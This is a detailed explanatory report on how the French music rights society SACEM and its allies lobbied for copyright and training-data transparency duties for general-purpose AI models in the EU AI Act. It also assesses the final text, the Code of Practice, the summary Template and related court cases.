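# SACEM's lobbying on copyright and transparency duties for general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

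## SACEM and its refusal of unlicensed AI training

SACEM (Société des auteurs, compositeurs et éditeurs de musique) is the French society that manages copyright for songwriters, composers and music publishers. From 2023 it campaigned for the European Union's AI Act to make developers of general-purpose AI models respect copyright and disclose the works they train on. General-purpose AI models, called "foundation models" in earlier drafts of the Act, can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. The Act of June 2024 requires their developers to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. It does not require them to list individual works, and it creates no right to payment.

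The European Parliament, the Council of member states and the Commission agreed that wording in a trilogue, the negotiation that settles the final text of an EU law. SACEM lobbied on it in its own name in France and through an umbrella body in Brussels. Its reasons go back to October 2023, when it refused to let AI developers use its members' music for free and then had no way to check whether they complied.

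### A business built on permission

SACEM is a collective management organisation. It licenses many authors' works together, collects the fees, deducts its costs and distributes the rest. A radio station cannot bargain with every songwriter whose work it plays, so it takes one licence from SACEM for the whole repertoire. SACEM can offer this licence because its members exclusively assign it their rights of public performance and mechanical reproduction, as it explains in its May 2025 brochure on AI. Its president, the composer Patrick Sigwalt, told Isabelle Szczepanski (2026), in *Patrick Sigwalt, Sacem's President*, that creators own and run the society and that the same payment rules apply to stars and beginners.

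According to SACEM's *2025 Results* (2026), the society collected €859 million in France in 2025 and another €845 million from digital services and from abroad. Its costs were 9.8% of revenue. It distributed €1.502 billion, 9% more than the year before, to 663,000 artists and publishers. These recipients far outnumber its roughly 251,000 members because SACEM also collects for international publishers and for foreign societies that entrust their repertoires to it. All of this licensing income depends on the power to withhold permission, so SACEM cannot sell licences for uses that the law allows without one.

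In Brussels, SACEM belongs to GESAC, the European umbrella body of authors' societies, whose 32 members together represent over one million creators and other rightholders. According to GESAC's *Who we are*, Jean-Loup Tournier, then head of SACEM, founded the body with ten other societies in December 1990, as the Commission was starting to harmonise copyright across the single market. SACEM's deputy chief executive, David El Sayegh, now chairs GESAC's board. But GESAC speaks for all its members, so its positions are not SACEM's alone.

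### The text and data mining exception

Training a model on music means copying recordings, scores or lyrics onto the developer's machines, and copyright law reserves copying to the rightholder. A developer in Europe therefore needs a licence or an exception. AI companies invoke the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets anyone, including commercial companies, copy works to analyse them automatically.

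The developer must first have lawful access to the work, for instance because the rightholder has put it on an open web page. A file from a pirate library does not qualify. With lawful access, the developer may copy the work and extract data from it without asking or paying, and may keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. Under Article 4(3), the exception no longer applies once the rightholder has "expressly reserved" the use of the work in "an appropriate manner", such as machine-readable means for content online. After this reservation, known as the opt-out, the developer needs permission to mine the work, which the rightholder can refuse or charge for.

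The EU adopted the directive more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and lawyers still disagree on whether the exception covers generative AI. Numeum, the French technology industry's trade body, says in *La propriété intellectuelle à l'heure de l'intelligence artificielle générative* (2024) that it does, subject to the opt-out. The public affairs director of the French developer Mistral AI told deputies the same in January 2026. The deputy Emmanuel Maurel quotes this testimony in a report to the National Assembly, *L'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He concedes that the AI Act seems to confirm this reading, since Article 53 requires developers to respect opt-outs made under the directive.

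Maurel also sets out the case against it. International copyright law allows exceptions only in special cases that do not harm the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice the rightholder. The law professor Alexandra Bensamoun has asked whether copying on such a large scale can still be a "special case", and whether it undercuts the market in which rightholders could sell licences. In May 2025 a Hungarian court referred a dispute over a chatbot and press content to the Court of Justice of the EU, which will have to decide whether the exception applies there. Maurel thought the court might rule in early 2027.

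SACEM could opt out without first settling whether the text and data mining exception covers AI training. Developers already needed a licence if the exception does not cover training, and they need one after an opt-out even if it does.

### The opt-out of October 2023

On 12 October 2023, SACEM announced that it was opting its repertoire out of text and data mining. It relied on Article L122-5-3 of the French Intellectual Property Code, which implements Article 4(3) of the EU copyright directive. Anyone who wanted to mine its members' works for a training database would have to ask SACEM first and negotiate terms.

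SACEM opted out of the European data mining exception so that it could license its music for AI training. "Our aim is not to ban AI, or to slow down its development," its chief executive, Cécile Rap-Veber, said in a statement quoted in Complete Music Update's *SACEM formally opts out of European data mining exception* (2023). She wanted AI to be "more virtuous and transparent". In *AI data mining*, the lawyer Brad Spitz (2024) concluded that SACEM was recreating an exclusive right so that it could negotiate with the major AI companies, much as it does with any other large user of music.

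In June 2026 the deputy Véronique Ludmann stated in a written question to the culture minister, *Effectivité du droit d'opposition des auteurs à l'usage de leurs oeuvres*, that SACEM and two other French authors' societies, SACD and SCAM, had notified hundreds of AI providers since October 2023 and that most had not replied. She gave no source for this and asked the government how many notifications the societies had sent and how many providers had respected them. The minister's answer of 11 August 2026 gives no figures but restates the law that a provider that ignores a valid opt-out is liable for infringement, in civil and criminal proceedings, and that it is up to the courts to apply the penalties.

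Maurel's findings fit Ludmann's claim. Maurel found a few licences between AI companies and the press, such as OpenAI's with *Le Monde* and Mistral's with Agence France-Presse, and almost none in other cultural sectors. SACEM has continued to seek licences since 2025.

### Why a refusal is hard to enforce

Spitz pointed out in January 2024 that rightholders had no standard way to opt out, and the directive does not prescribe one, as the French Sénat noted in its work on a bill about AI and culture. SACEM's public statement covers its whole repertoire, but its members' songs circulate on streaming services, video platforms and lyrics pages that SACEM does not run. A program that gathers files from those sites will not find the statement there. ADAGP, the French society for visual artists, tried to address this problem in *Artificial intelligence* (2024) by supplementing its own opt-out with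 a list of the artists concerned and a machine-readable summary.

The larger problem is evidence, and better signals would not solve it. A court can punish a breach of the opt-out only if somebody shows that the developer copied a particular work, and that it did so after the reservation or without lawful access. SACEM cannot see any of this, because the copying takes place inside the developer's systems. *AI and Music*, a study that SACEM and its German counterpart GEMA commissioned from the consultancy Goldmedia, observes that there is usually only the model's output to go on. If a prompt for an artist's style yields something very close to that artist's songs, one may infer that the songs were in the training data. This is weak proof for most of a large catalogue, and a song can also shape a model without ever resurfacing in recognisable form.

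Developers disclosed little voluntarily at the time. In the month SACEM opted out, researchers at Stanford University scored ten leading developers on 100 indicators of transparency, some of which concerned training data. The best developer met 54 indicators and the average was 37, according to Goldmedia.

This lack of information also hampers licensing. A developer that expects nobody to detect its copying has little reason to pay for permission, and neither side can price a licence well without knowing how much music went into the model. SACEM would also need to know whose works a licensee used, because it pays members according to the use of their works. Goldmedia concluded that consent "presupposes the need for transparency obligations for AI developers". SACEM's lobbying rests on the same reasoning. The right to refuse already existed in French and EU law, but developers had no duty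 to disclose enough for SACEM to use it.

### Whether SACEM may refuse and license for its members

Spitz objected on behalf of songwriters. SACEM's rules require members to assign it the performance and reproduction rights in all their current and future works. SACEM appears to have assumed that, by accepting its statutes, members also transferred their right to opt out of data mining. Spitz called this "far from obvious". A songwriter might not want any AI company to use her work at any price, but SACEM's licence would override her choice. He thought SACEM might need specific authorisation from the members who wanted such licences, and he did not rule out litigation between authors and SACEM.

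In a comment on Wolters Kluwer's *AI data mining*, a copy of Spitz's post, the reader Anne Moreau separated SACEM's power to opt out from its power to license, which Spitz had treated together. She argued that SACEM must refuse AI developers precisely because its members have not authorised it to grant them any rights. In her view, the opt-out is valid, but a later licence needs each author's express agreement.

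In its May 2025 brochure, SACEM wrote that it had opted out by virtue of the rights it holds, so members need not do so themselves. It added that only SACEM, not the member, can authorise use by an AI tool, because the assignment of rights is exclusive. This position rests on the reading that Spitz doubts. The brochure does not explain why an assignment of "mechanical reproduction" extends to data mining, and it offers no procedure for members who want to refuse AI use altogether. The performers' society Adami was more cautious. According to Adami's *AI*, it consulted its more than 49,000 artists before opting out on their behalf.

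### The Goldmedia study

SACEM asked its members about AI only after the opt-out, when Goldmedia ran an online survey of SACEM and GEMA members between 30 October and 20 November 2023. Of the two societies' roughly 290,000 members, 15,073 took part, a response rate of 5.2% (4.7% at SACEM). Among respondents, 95% agreed that AI providers should have to disclose their use of copyrighted works as training data. About 90% said that developers must ask copyright holders for permission, but the statement did not specify whether the songwriter or the society should give it.

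In the same survey, 71% agreed that AI could leave music creators unable to make a living from their work. But only 26% thought that AI music was increasingly replacing music made by humans, and 38% disagreed. Only about one member in twenty responded, so members already worried about AI may well be overrepresented in all these figures.

In the study's best-known forecast, Goldmedia estimated that generative AI would put up to 27% of music creators' revenues in France and Germany at risk by 2028, a loss of €950 million in that year and about €2.7 billion from 2023 to 2028. Goldmedia first projected revenues without generative AI, assuming they would keep growing at their average rate from 2017 to 2022. For each source of income, such as streaming, television or background music in shops, it then estimated the share that AI music would replace by 2028, using expert interviews, other research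 and the two societies' data for 2022. It added up these shares to get the 27%.

The forecast depends heavily on the experts' guesses about substitution, and over a third of the total loss falls in the final year, the furthest from any data. The loss is measured against expected growth, so the forecast could prove right even if creators' revenues rose every year. The €2.7 billion is the forecast loss to competition from AI music, chiefly in generic work such as production music for television. That competition would continue even if every developer had paid for its training data. The figure excludes unpaid licence fees for training, which Goldmedia showed only as a schematic curve, without an amount.

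SACEM and GEMA paid for the study, and both would collect the licence fees it supports. Their joint press release, published by GEMA, stated the findings more strongly than the study did. It dropped the "up to" before the 27%, and it said that 71% believed AI "will deprive them of their income", when the study's 71% thought AI could leave creators unable to earn a living. In the same release, Rap-Veber called on the French and German governments not to oppose effective transparency requirements for generative AI companies in the AI Act, whose text the EU was then finalising.

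## How SACEM and its allies campaigned during the AI Act negotiations

The European Parliament voted for a disclosure duty in June 2023. GESAC signed a joint letter on the AI Act in July, and SACEM signed another in September. The duty was already in draft by then, so the two bodies spent the negotiations defending it and trying to make it stricter. SACEM addressed the French government as part of a large national coalition, while GESAC lobbied the EU institutions alongside other umbrella bodies in Brussels.

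### How the disclosure duty entered the Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and its text mentioned chatbots only once. As late as February 2023, Dragoș Tudorache, a member of the European Parliament (MEP) who was helping to draft Parliament's version, said that the Act would not cover generative AI in depth. *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, a Reuters article by Coulter and Mukherjee, describes how this changed, based on interviews with four lawmakers and two other people close to the talks. On 17 April 2023, Tudorache and his colleague Brando Benifei proposed that companies should disclose any copyrighted material they used to train generative AI. MEPs from several parties backed the idea, and a small group agreed on a draft within 11 days.

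Some MEPs wanted to go further. Axel Voss, a conservative, proposed that companies ask rightholders for permission before using their works, which would have spared SACEM from having to opt out. His colleagues rejected this as too restrictive for a young industry. *EU proposes new copyright rules for generative AI* (Mukherjee, Foo and Coulter, 2023) reports that some committee members had first wanted to ban copyrighted training material altogether. The parties could agree on disclosure, which was a milder option.

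The draft that leaked in April required providers of generative models to publish "a summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law". Article 28b(4)(c) of the consolidated draft reproduced by the law firm Freshfields requires a "sufficiently detailed" summary, which left room to argue over how much detail was enough. MEPs adopted their negotiating position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

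In *Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (2023), the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais saw the duty as a response to growing calls for transparency and cited two of them. One was an appeal by authors and performers dated 19 April, two days after Tudorache and Benifei reportedly made their proposal, so it could have influenced the drafting but is unlikely to have inspired the original idea. The other came from Communia, an association that defends the public domain and often opposes rightholders. It wanted creators to know whether developers were using their works, so that they could decide whether to opt out. In *The EU jeopardises copyright system in an artificial intelligence hysteria*, the Finnish law firm Turre suspected strong lobbying by rightholder organisations, as well as panic about AI. Neither Quintais nor the Reuters reporters mention SACEM or GESAC.

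The EU's lobbying register contains little evidence of earlier work by either body on the issue. LobbyFacts' *Société des Auteurs, Compositeurs et Editeurs de Musique*, a card of register data from April 2024, lists AI among the files that SACEM follows. SACEM declared spending of €100,000 to €199,999 on EU lobbying in 2022, and three lobbyists, equivalent to 1.25 full-time posts. It had held 17 high-level meetings with the Commission since November 2014, the last in September 2021. Most were about copyright and none concerned AI. GESAC spent more, between €600,000 and €699,999 in 2023, according to LobbyFacts' *Groupement Européen des Sociétés d'Auteurs et Compositeurs*. Its last listed meeting, in February 2022, covered music streaming, contracts that buy out authors' rights and the recovery of the cultural sector. By contrast, LobbyFacts' *Universal Music Group NV* shows that Universal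 Music discussed "AI Act, copyright" with the staff of a Commission vice-president on 12 May 2023.

These lists cover only commissioners, their personal staff and directors-general. They leave out lower-ranking officials, national governments and MEPs. MEPs wrote Article 28b(4), and SACEM or GESAC may have spoken to them in the spring of 2023 without it appearing in the lists. But nothing in the register or the Reuters accounts indicates that the idea came from either body. Their later letters could affect only whether the duty survived the trilogue and how much detail it required.

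### SACEM's appeal to the French government

On 29 September 2023, SACEM and more than 70 other French organisations wrote to Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne, whose government posed part of the threat to the transparency duty. France had traditionally spoken up for the creative industries in Brussels but had recently expressed reservations about transparency duties in the Act, according to *Let's build a world-class AI that respects literary and artistic property rights* (2023), a report on the letter by CEPIC, a trade body for picture agencies.

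The groups that signed the Collectif de la création et des industries culturelles' letter *AI ACT* (2023) ranged from authors' societies and record producers to newspaper publishers, booksellers and performers' unions. They asked Borne to preserve and improve Article 28b(4) in the trilogue rather than rally other member states against it. They called the summary Parliament had voted for "largely insufficient" and wanted the Act to require a detailed list of the works used and their sources, which developers would keep available to rightholders.

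The signatories based their case on the same problem of evidence that SACEM faced after opting out, calling generative AI systems "black boxes". They pointed to chatbots that reproduced whole passages of *Harry Potter* and to AI songs in the style of Drake, Angèle and Johnny Hallyday. They said they wanted to enforce existing rights and did not seek new ones.

The signatories also feared that companies would take over projects that had begun as research, because the 2019 copyright directive has a separate exception for scientific research that rightholders cannot opt out of. Quintais describes such a case, in which Stability AI, the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion, apparently paid the German non-profit LAION to produce its training dataset. A list of sources would help rightholders trace such a dataset to its origin.

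The letter also went to the ministers for the economy, culture and digital affairs, to Thierry Breton, the European commissioner for the internal market, and to the two chairs of the government's new committee on generative AI. SACEM's name appears in an alphabetical list, and the contact address belonged to the coalition. The letter shows that SACEM backed these demands, but not how much of the drafting or follow-up it did. Other societies also acted on their own. A written question published by the Assemblée nationale relays a complaint from SACD, the society of dramatic authors, that a French minister wanted both to avoid regulating AI and to weaken copyright.

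### The dispute over self-regulation in November 2023

The French government did not change its position that autumn. On 10 November, the news site Euractiv reported that the whole Act was at risk because France, with German and Italian support, opposed any rules for foundation models. On 17 November, 80 French organisations, again including SACEM, replied with a public statement, which the photographers' union UPP reproduced in *Collective letter* (2023).

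The signatories said they were astonished by France's reported position, because President Macron had said in a speech at Villers-Cotterêts that France was right to defend copyright in AI. They argued that lawmakers should keep a transparency duty, the principle behind Article 28b(4), even if they dropped specific rules for foundation models. They did not repeat the demand for a detailed list of works. Seven weeks earlier, in September, the coalition had tried to strengthen the article.

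The three governments circulated their joint paper on 18 November, a day after the statement. They argued that the risks lay in the uses of AI, not in the technology, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. They proposed that developers of foundation models follow a code of conduct and publish technical sheets on each model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. Agence Europe's account mentions no disclosure of copyrighted works. Sanctions would come only after repeated breaches. A Parliament official called the paper "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv (2023).

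Under this plan SACEM would have had no binding disclosure duty to invoke, but on 9 December the negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models, including compliance with copyright law and a summary of training content. *Generative AI, Copyright, and the Latest AI Act* (DDG, 2023), written by French lawyers, says that the Parliament and the Council appeared to have responded to the 80 organisations. The order of events fits that reading, but it also fits the simpler explanation that Parliament and Spain already wanted binding rules. Spain chaired the Council and had put copyright duties into its own proposals in October.

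### GESAC's demands in Brussels

In Brussels, GESAC had been making similar demands since the summer. It joined eleven other European and international bodies, representing publishers, record companies, film producers and picture agencies, in a letter to the EU institutions. SACEM did not sign the letter in its own name. GESAC's copy, *AI Act and use of copyright-protected content in AI systems*, is undated, but the recording industry body IFPI's *European creators and right holders call for meaningful transparency obligations on AI* (2023) dates the letter to 19 July 2023.

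The twelve bodies called Parliament's text a step in the right direction and asked for three additions:

- Developers should keep detailed records of the protected works they used and of the basis on which they had obtained them, going back to the start of development, and make these records available to rightholders.
- The duty should cover every system on offer in the EU, or whose output people use there, wherever the developer trained it.
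- If a developer failed to keep such records, the law should presume that it had used the data in question.

The second demand was meant to prevent what the signatories called "AI laundering", in which a developer trains its model in a country with looser rules and then sells it in Europe. This was a realistic concern because US law, according to Quintais, is arguably among the most permissive in the world for data mining.

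The third demand would shift the burden of proof to developers without records, who would have to prove that they had not used the work. This demand does not appear in the letter to Borne, but French legislators later included a presumption of use in a bill.

GESAC also campaigned in its own name. Ahead of a trilogue meeting on 24 October, GESAC (2023) welcomed a Spanish presidency paper proposing that developers demonstrate "adequate measures" to comply with copyright law, in particular with opt-outs. It also wanted developers to give rightholders, on request, enough information to identify protected works. GESAC argued that this would be a small burden on developers because they already kept records of their training data for their own purposes.

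The best-documented contact between an authors' society and EU policymakers involves SACEM's German counterpart, GEMA. GEMA's *AI Act* (2023) describes a discussion it held in Brussels on 15 November with Bavaria's representation to the EU. Voss took part, as did Renate Nikolay, a deputy director-general in the Commission department responsible for digital policy. GEMA's chief executive, Tobias Holzmüller, called transparency "a basic requirement" and said nobody would understand if the Act failed over it. Nikolay agreed that generative AI must not make opting out harder or impossible, but she thought the AI Act could not settle every question and expected the next Commission to return to copyright. LobbyFacts lists only the meetings of officials who rank above her, so it would not show contact of this kind even if SACEM or GESAC had sought it.

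Other creators' groups campaigned separately from GESAC and the publishers. On 26 September, several creative workers' organisations published the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Draft AI Act* (2023), which also raised the use of their members' voices, likenesses and personal data. In November, some fifteen organisations of journalists, translators, scriptwriters and songwriters asked that companies deploying AI prove that it was trained legally, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, fifteen creative industry organisations want stricter provisions on system transparency*. Such a rule would place the burden of proof on the company from the start, not only when its records were missing.

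### Objections from technology firms and open-culture groups

The technology trade body Numeum argued that copyright did not belong in the AI Act. Its declaration of late November 2023, *Intelligence artificielle*, described the Act as a product safety law and objected to a copyright deal put together at the last minute without an impact study. Numeum said the existing law was working, citing the many recent opt-outs, and proposed that rightholders, researchers, AI companies and citizens examine the matter together and build a consensus.

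The rightholders had a good answer to the last point. SACEM's opt-out six weeks earlier had shown that a rightholder could object, but not that any developer had complied. GESAC had said in October that, without records, nobody could apply the existing law to generative AI. Numeum's objection about haste was stronger. Quintais, who favoured transparency, had complained in May that lawmakers added the duty without assessing its impact, and the French coalition did not address this in either of its texts. Still, reaching a consensus outside the Act would have taken time, and developers would have had no duty to disclose in the meantime.

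Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the widely used open licences, accepted disclosure but opposed a list of works. Its joint statement with Communia, *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (23 October 2023), supported more openness about all training data, copyrighted or not, and welcomed a duty to disclose how developers comply with copyright. The two organisations considered an item-by-item list impractical, and unnecessary for checking whether developers respected opt-outs. They wanted lighter duties for small firms, non-commercial projects and open-source models, because heavy ones might leave AI development to a few large companies.

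The French coalition responded to the charge of impracticality by saying that developers could easily keep a record of their sources. This is plausible for sources, but the coalition had also asked for a list of works, and a log of downloaded files does not identify the works in them. Quintais thought it impossible to list all or most of the protected works and their owners. Copyright arises without registration and protects even slightly original material, its ownership can differ from country to country, and data on owners is poor. The lawyers at DDG added that developers may be badly placed to judge whether copyright protects a given item.

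A list of sources might still have helped SACEM, which represents nearly 100 million works and has its own data on them. It could have searched a list of web addresses or file names for its repertoire, even if the developer named no songwriters. Quintais made a similar suggestion, that rightholders get access to the datasets themselves. Creative Commons' claim that detail is unnecessary is harder to accept, because a rightholder cannot check whether a developer respected an opt-out if the description omits the site or collection the work came from.

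Numeum also warned that small companies and start-ups would be the first victims of hasty rules. Ten days earlier, the French coalition had dismissed the idea of a disproportionate burden and argued that disclosure would protect start-ups from a possible wave of lawsuits. Neither side gave cost figures. The coalition's argument holds for a start-up that has licensed its training data, but one that has not could face more legal risk, because disclosing its sources would give rightholders evidence against it. The coalition also did not respond to the proposal for lighter duties for small developers, which would have met part of Numeum's concern while keeping disclosure.

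### From the political agreement to Parliament's vote

After the deal of 9 December, GESAC shifted its focus to how the EU would implement the transparency obligations. In *EU policymakers reach agreement on the AI Act* (2023), it welcomed these "minimum transparency obligations" and asked for robust implementation that would let rightholders exercise their rights in practice. Officials still had to finish the wording, and the Commission's new AI Office would work out the practical arrangements.

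First the member states had to approve the text. On 1 February 2024, the day before their ambassadors voted on it, a coalition of more than 200 cultural organisations urged them to accept it. In an appeal published by the visual artists' body EVA (2024), the coalition described the duties on general-purpose models as "light-touch" and as a minimum to build on. Several of the same bodies had pressed for a presumption of use the previous July, but now they argued that member states should vote for the duties because they were modest.

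CEPIC's *EU AI ACT Statement* (2024) lists GESAC among its signatories, but not SACEM. This does not prove that SACEM stayed out, because the list has only 106 names and also omits EVA, which said it had joined the appeal. Several French organisations that had signed the letter to Borne do appear on the list, including the book publishers' and record producers' associations.

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. GESAC and 20 other bodies thanked MEPs the same day in a statement that also appears in SAA's *EU AI Act* (2024). SACEM is not on the full list of signatories published by APA (2024), an Italian association of audiovisual producers. The signatories called the new duties a "first step" and described the required summary as one "of the works used" for training, although the Act mentions only training content. They asked for a formal and direct part in drafting the template,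 which would determine how much developers had to reveal.

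## What the final text requires and how far it meets the demands

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets out both copyright duties, the copyright policy in paragraph 1(c) and the training-content summary in paragraph 1(d). The Act requires much less detail than SACEM and GESAC wanted, and it strengthened AI companies' claim that they may train on any work whose owner has not opted out.

### Who must comply, and with what

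The copyright duties apply to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers of free and open-source models. Article 53 exempts those providers from two of its other duties, on technical documentation and on information for companies that build on the model.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model could exclude some music generators. To qualify, a model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The developer of a model that only generates songs could argue that it doesn't meet this definition. If that argument succeeded, some of the services that compete most directly with SACEM's members would escape both duties.

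The copyright policy must cover all EU copyright law, and in particular the provider must identify and respect opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". This helps SACEM because providers now have to look for opt-outs themselves, and SACEM's public statement cannot reach every website that carries its members' songs. Article 53 does not specify how thoroughly providers must search, and they do not have to publish the policy. Recital 105 restates the existing rule that mining a work after an opt-out requires the rightholder's permission.

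Under Recital 106, any provider that places a model on the EU market should have a copyright policy, wherever the model was trained, so that no provider gains an advantage by applying lower copyright standards than the EU's. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but cannot create duties on their own. Paul Keller of the think tank Open Future, in *A first look at the copyright relevant parts* (Wolters Kluwer, 2023), thought the recital necessary but was unsure whether it was "legally feasible or effective". Copyright is territorial, so US law normally governs copying in California. The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, may be able to penalise a provider for an inadequate policy, but that does not give a French songwriter a claim under French law for copying done abroad.

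According to recital 107 of the EU AI Act, the training-content summary should help copyright holders enforce their rights, for example by listing the main datasets and describing other sources in narrative form. But it should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and must take account of trade secrets. Under recital 108, the AI Office checks whether providers have fulfilled their duties but does not assess the training data work by work, so a songwriter who suspects infringement still has to go to court.

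The table compares the main demands in the letters of July and September 2023 with the adopted text.

| Demand | Adopted text | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| A detailed list of the works used | A public summary of training content that need not name any work | No |
| Detailed records open to rightholders | Technical documentation for the AI Office and national authorities, which must keep it confidential | No |
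| Duties that also cover models trained abroad | Both duties apply to models on the EU market, and recital 106 confirms this for the copyright policy | Largely |
| A presumption of use where records are missing | No such rule | No |

The summary required by the final text covers all training content, while Parliament's draft covered only copyrighted training data. Keller called this a clear improvement, because developers no longer have to work out which items copyright protects. Quintais and the lawyers at DDG had raised the same difficulty.

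### Whether the mining exception covers AI training

The Act tells developers to respect opt-outs under Article 4(3) of the 2019 copyright directive, which implies that the text and data mining exception applies to training. Within days of the political agreement, Keller wrote that the reference "should put an end to this discussion", even if lawmakers had not had generative AI in mind in 2019. He welcomed the clarification, but it weakens rightholders' argument that training always needs a licence. Yet GESAC had welcomed the Spanish proposal of October 2023, which also relied on opt-outs.

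The contrary view is that a law on AI cannot settle the meaning of an earlier copyright directive. The duty to respect opt-outs also makes sense if only part of the training process, such as collecting and analysing texts, counts as mining. According to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright*, Like Company, a Hungarian publisher that sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, argued that training falls outside the exception because it causes economic harm and does not serve scientific research. The research argument is weak because Article 4 also covers commercial mining. The harm argument resembles Bensamoun's doubt that copying on this scale is compatible with international copyright law.

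GEMA has won two cases in Munich. In November 2025 the regional court ruled against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The court accepted that the exception can cover the copying needed to assemble training data. But it held that the model had memorised the lyrics and that this was a further act of copying. The exception did not cover that copying, the court found, because it no longer served analysis. The judgment was open to appeal.

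The same court ruled against the music generator Suno in July 2026, in a case about six compositions. According to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026), it found infringement in the training, the model's memorisation of the songs, the offering of the model and its outputs. Suno had circumvented download restrictions to take the songs from YouTube, so it lacked the lawful access that the text and data mining exception requires. The court applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reported that Suno must pay damages.

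Both judgments help rightholders whose songs reappear in a model's output, but neither establishes that a developer needs a licence to train on lawfully obtained songs whose owners have not opted out.

Like Company's dispute with Google could have settled that for the whole EU, but it may not. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice to reject the two questions about training as hypothetical. His two reasons, set out in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), were that there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and that training is not an "online use", the only kind of use covered by the press publishers' right on which the company relied. The publisher thus faced the same problem of evidence as SACEM, and may not get a ruling on the law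 because of it.

The Advocate General added that the exception generally allows training on protected works. The outline in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) shows that he considered and rejected the objection from international law that Bensamoun had raised. He warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), he also said that developers may not gather data from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites.

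The opinion does not bind the court, whose judges are still deliberating. If they follow it, they will rule on when a chatbot's answers infringe a publisher's rights, but not on training. National courts would then have only the Advocate General's view to guide them on training, and that view favours the AI companies.

Some scholars fear a ruling that goes too far the other way. The *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, written by a group of academics, warned that a rash decision could push Europe towards a "licensing economy" dominated by foreign multinationals, without ensuring that creators consent or receive a fair share. SACEM can answer the point about a fair share because it distributes licence fees, but its answer on consent is weaker, given Spitz's doubts about its mandate.

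### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

The Code of Practice of July 2025 turns the general duty to have a copyright policy into specific commitments. Providers can rely on it to show compliance, and those that do not sign must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Signatories of the copyright chapter undertake to:

- set out their copyright policy in a single document and assign responsibility for it within the company;
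- respect paywalls and other technical protections when they crawl the web, and exclude sites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent commercial infringers;
- obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers which pages to avoid, and other widely used machine-readable opt-outs;
- take technical steps to prevent infringing output, and prohibit infringing uses in their terms of service;
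- name a contact person for rightholders and handle their complaints.

The commitment on robots.txt helps rightholders who run the website being crawled. SACEM cannot edit the robots.txt file of a lyrics site or a video platform, so a crawler that obeys the file may still copy songs for which SACEM has reserved rights. The crawling commitments also do not apply to datasets that a developer gets from someone else.

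OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code in summer 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and xAI must still comply with Article 53, but they have not made the Code's commitments on copyright and transparency.

### What the Template asks for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out how much the training-content summary must reveal. A provider first states the types of data it used and the size of each within very broad ranges. The ranges for audio are less than 10,000 hours, 10,000 to one million hours, and more than one million hours. The provider then describes its sources, in detail that varies with where the data came from.

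| Source | What the provider must disclose |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each "large" dataset, meaning one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type; a general description of the others |
| Data licensed from rightholders | Whether it has such licences, and for what types of data |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are publicly known; otherwise a general description |
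| Data scraped from the web | Names and behaviour of its crawlers, period of collection, kinds of site, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Users' data | Whether it used such data, and from which of its services |
| AI-generated data | Which models produced it |
| Other sources, such as scanned books | A narrative description |

The provider must also describe what it did to respect opt-outs and remove illegal content. It must publish the summary no later than the model's release and, if it continues training on new data, update it every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

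The Commission explained that a list of individual works would go beyond the "summary" that the Act requires. It varied the level of detail to protect trade secrets, and required the least detail about licensed data because the rightholders concerned already know about the deal. That reasoning holds for a licensor, but a collective management organisation that is still negotiating learns only that the developer has paid someone for a type of content, such as audio.

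The rule on domains matters most to SACEM, whose members' songs appear on many websites. The provider ranks the domains it scraped by how much content it took from each, then lists the top 10%. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported uncertainty about the scope of this rule. The most natural reading is that the 10% refers to the number of domains, not their share of the data. Because the largest sites supply a disproportionate share of the text on the web, the listed domains could account for most of what the provider scraped, even though the other 90% of domains would go unlisted.

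Open Future, which had proposed its own design for the summary, found that the Commission had adopted much of the structure but weakened the detail. Its paper *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* objected in particular that broad ranges had replaced precise figures on the size and composition of datasets.

### An example: one song on a lyrics site

Suppose a SACEM member wrote the words and music of a song, and a lyrics site she does not control posted the words along with those of 40,000 other songs. A large developer scrapes two million domains between January 2022 and June 2025 and takes 12,000 pages from this site. The figures are invented.

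The developer must list its top 200,000 domains. If the lyrics site ranks 150,000th, the composer will find it on the list. She then knows that the developer trained on something from the site, but not whether it used her song. If the crawler chose pages at random, the chance that it did is 30%, but the summary does not give her the numbers to work that out. She also cannot tell when the crawler visited the site. SACEM opted out on 12 October 2023, about halfway through the collection period, so any copy could have been made before or after the opt-out.

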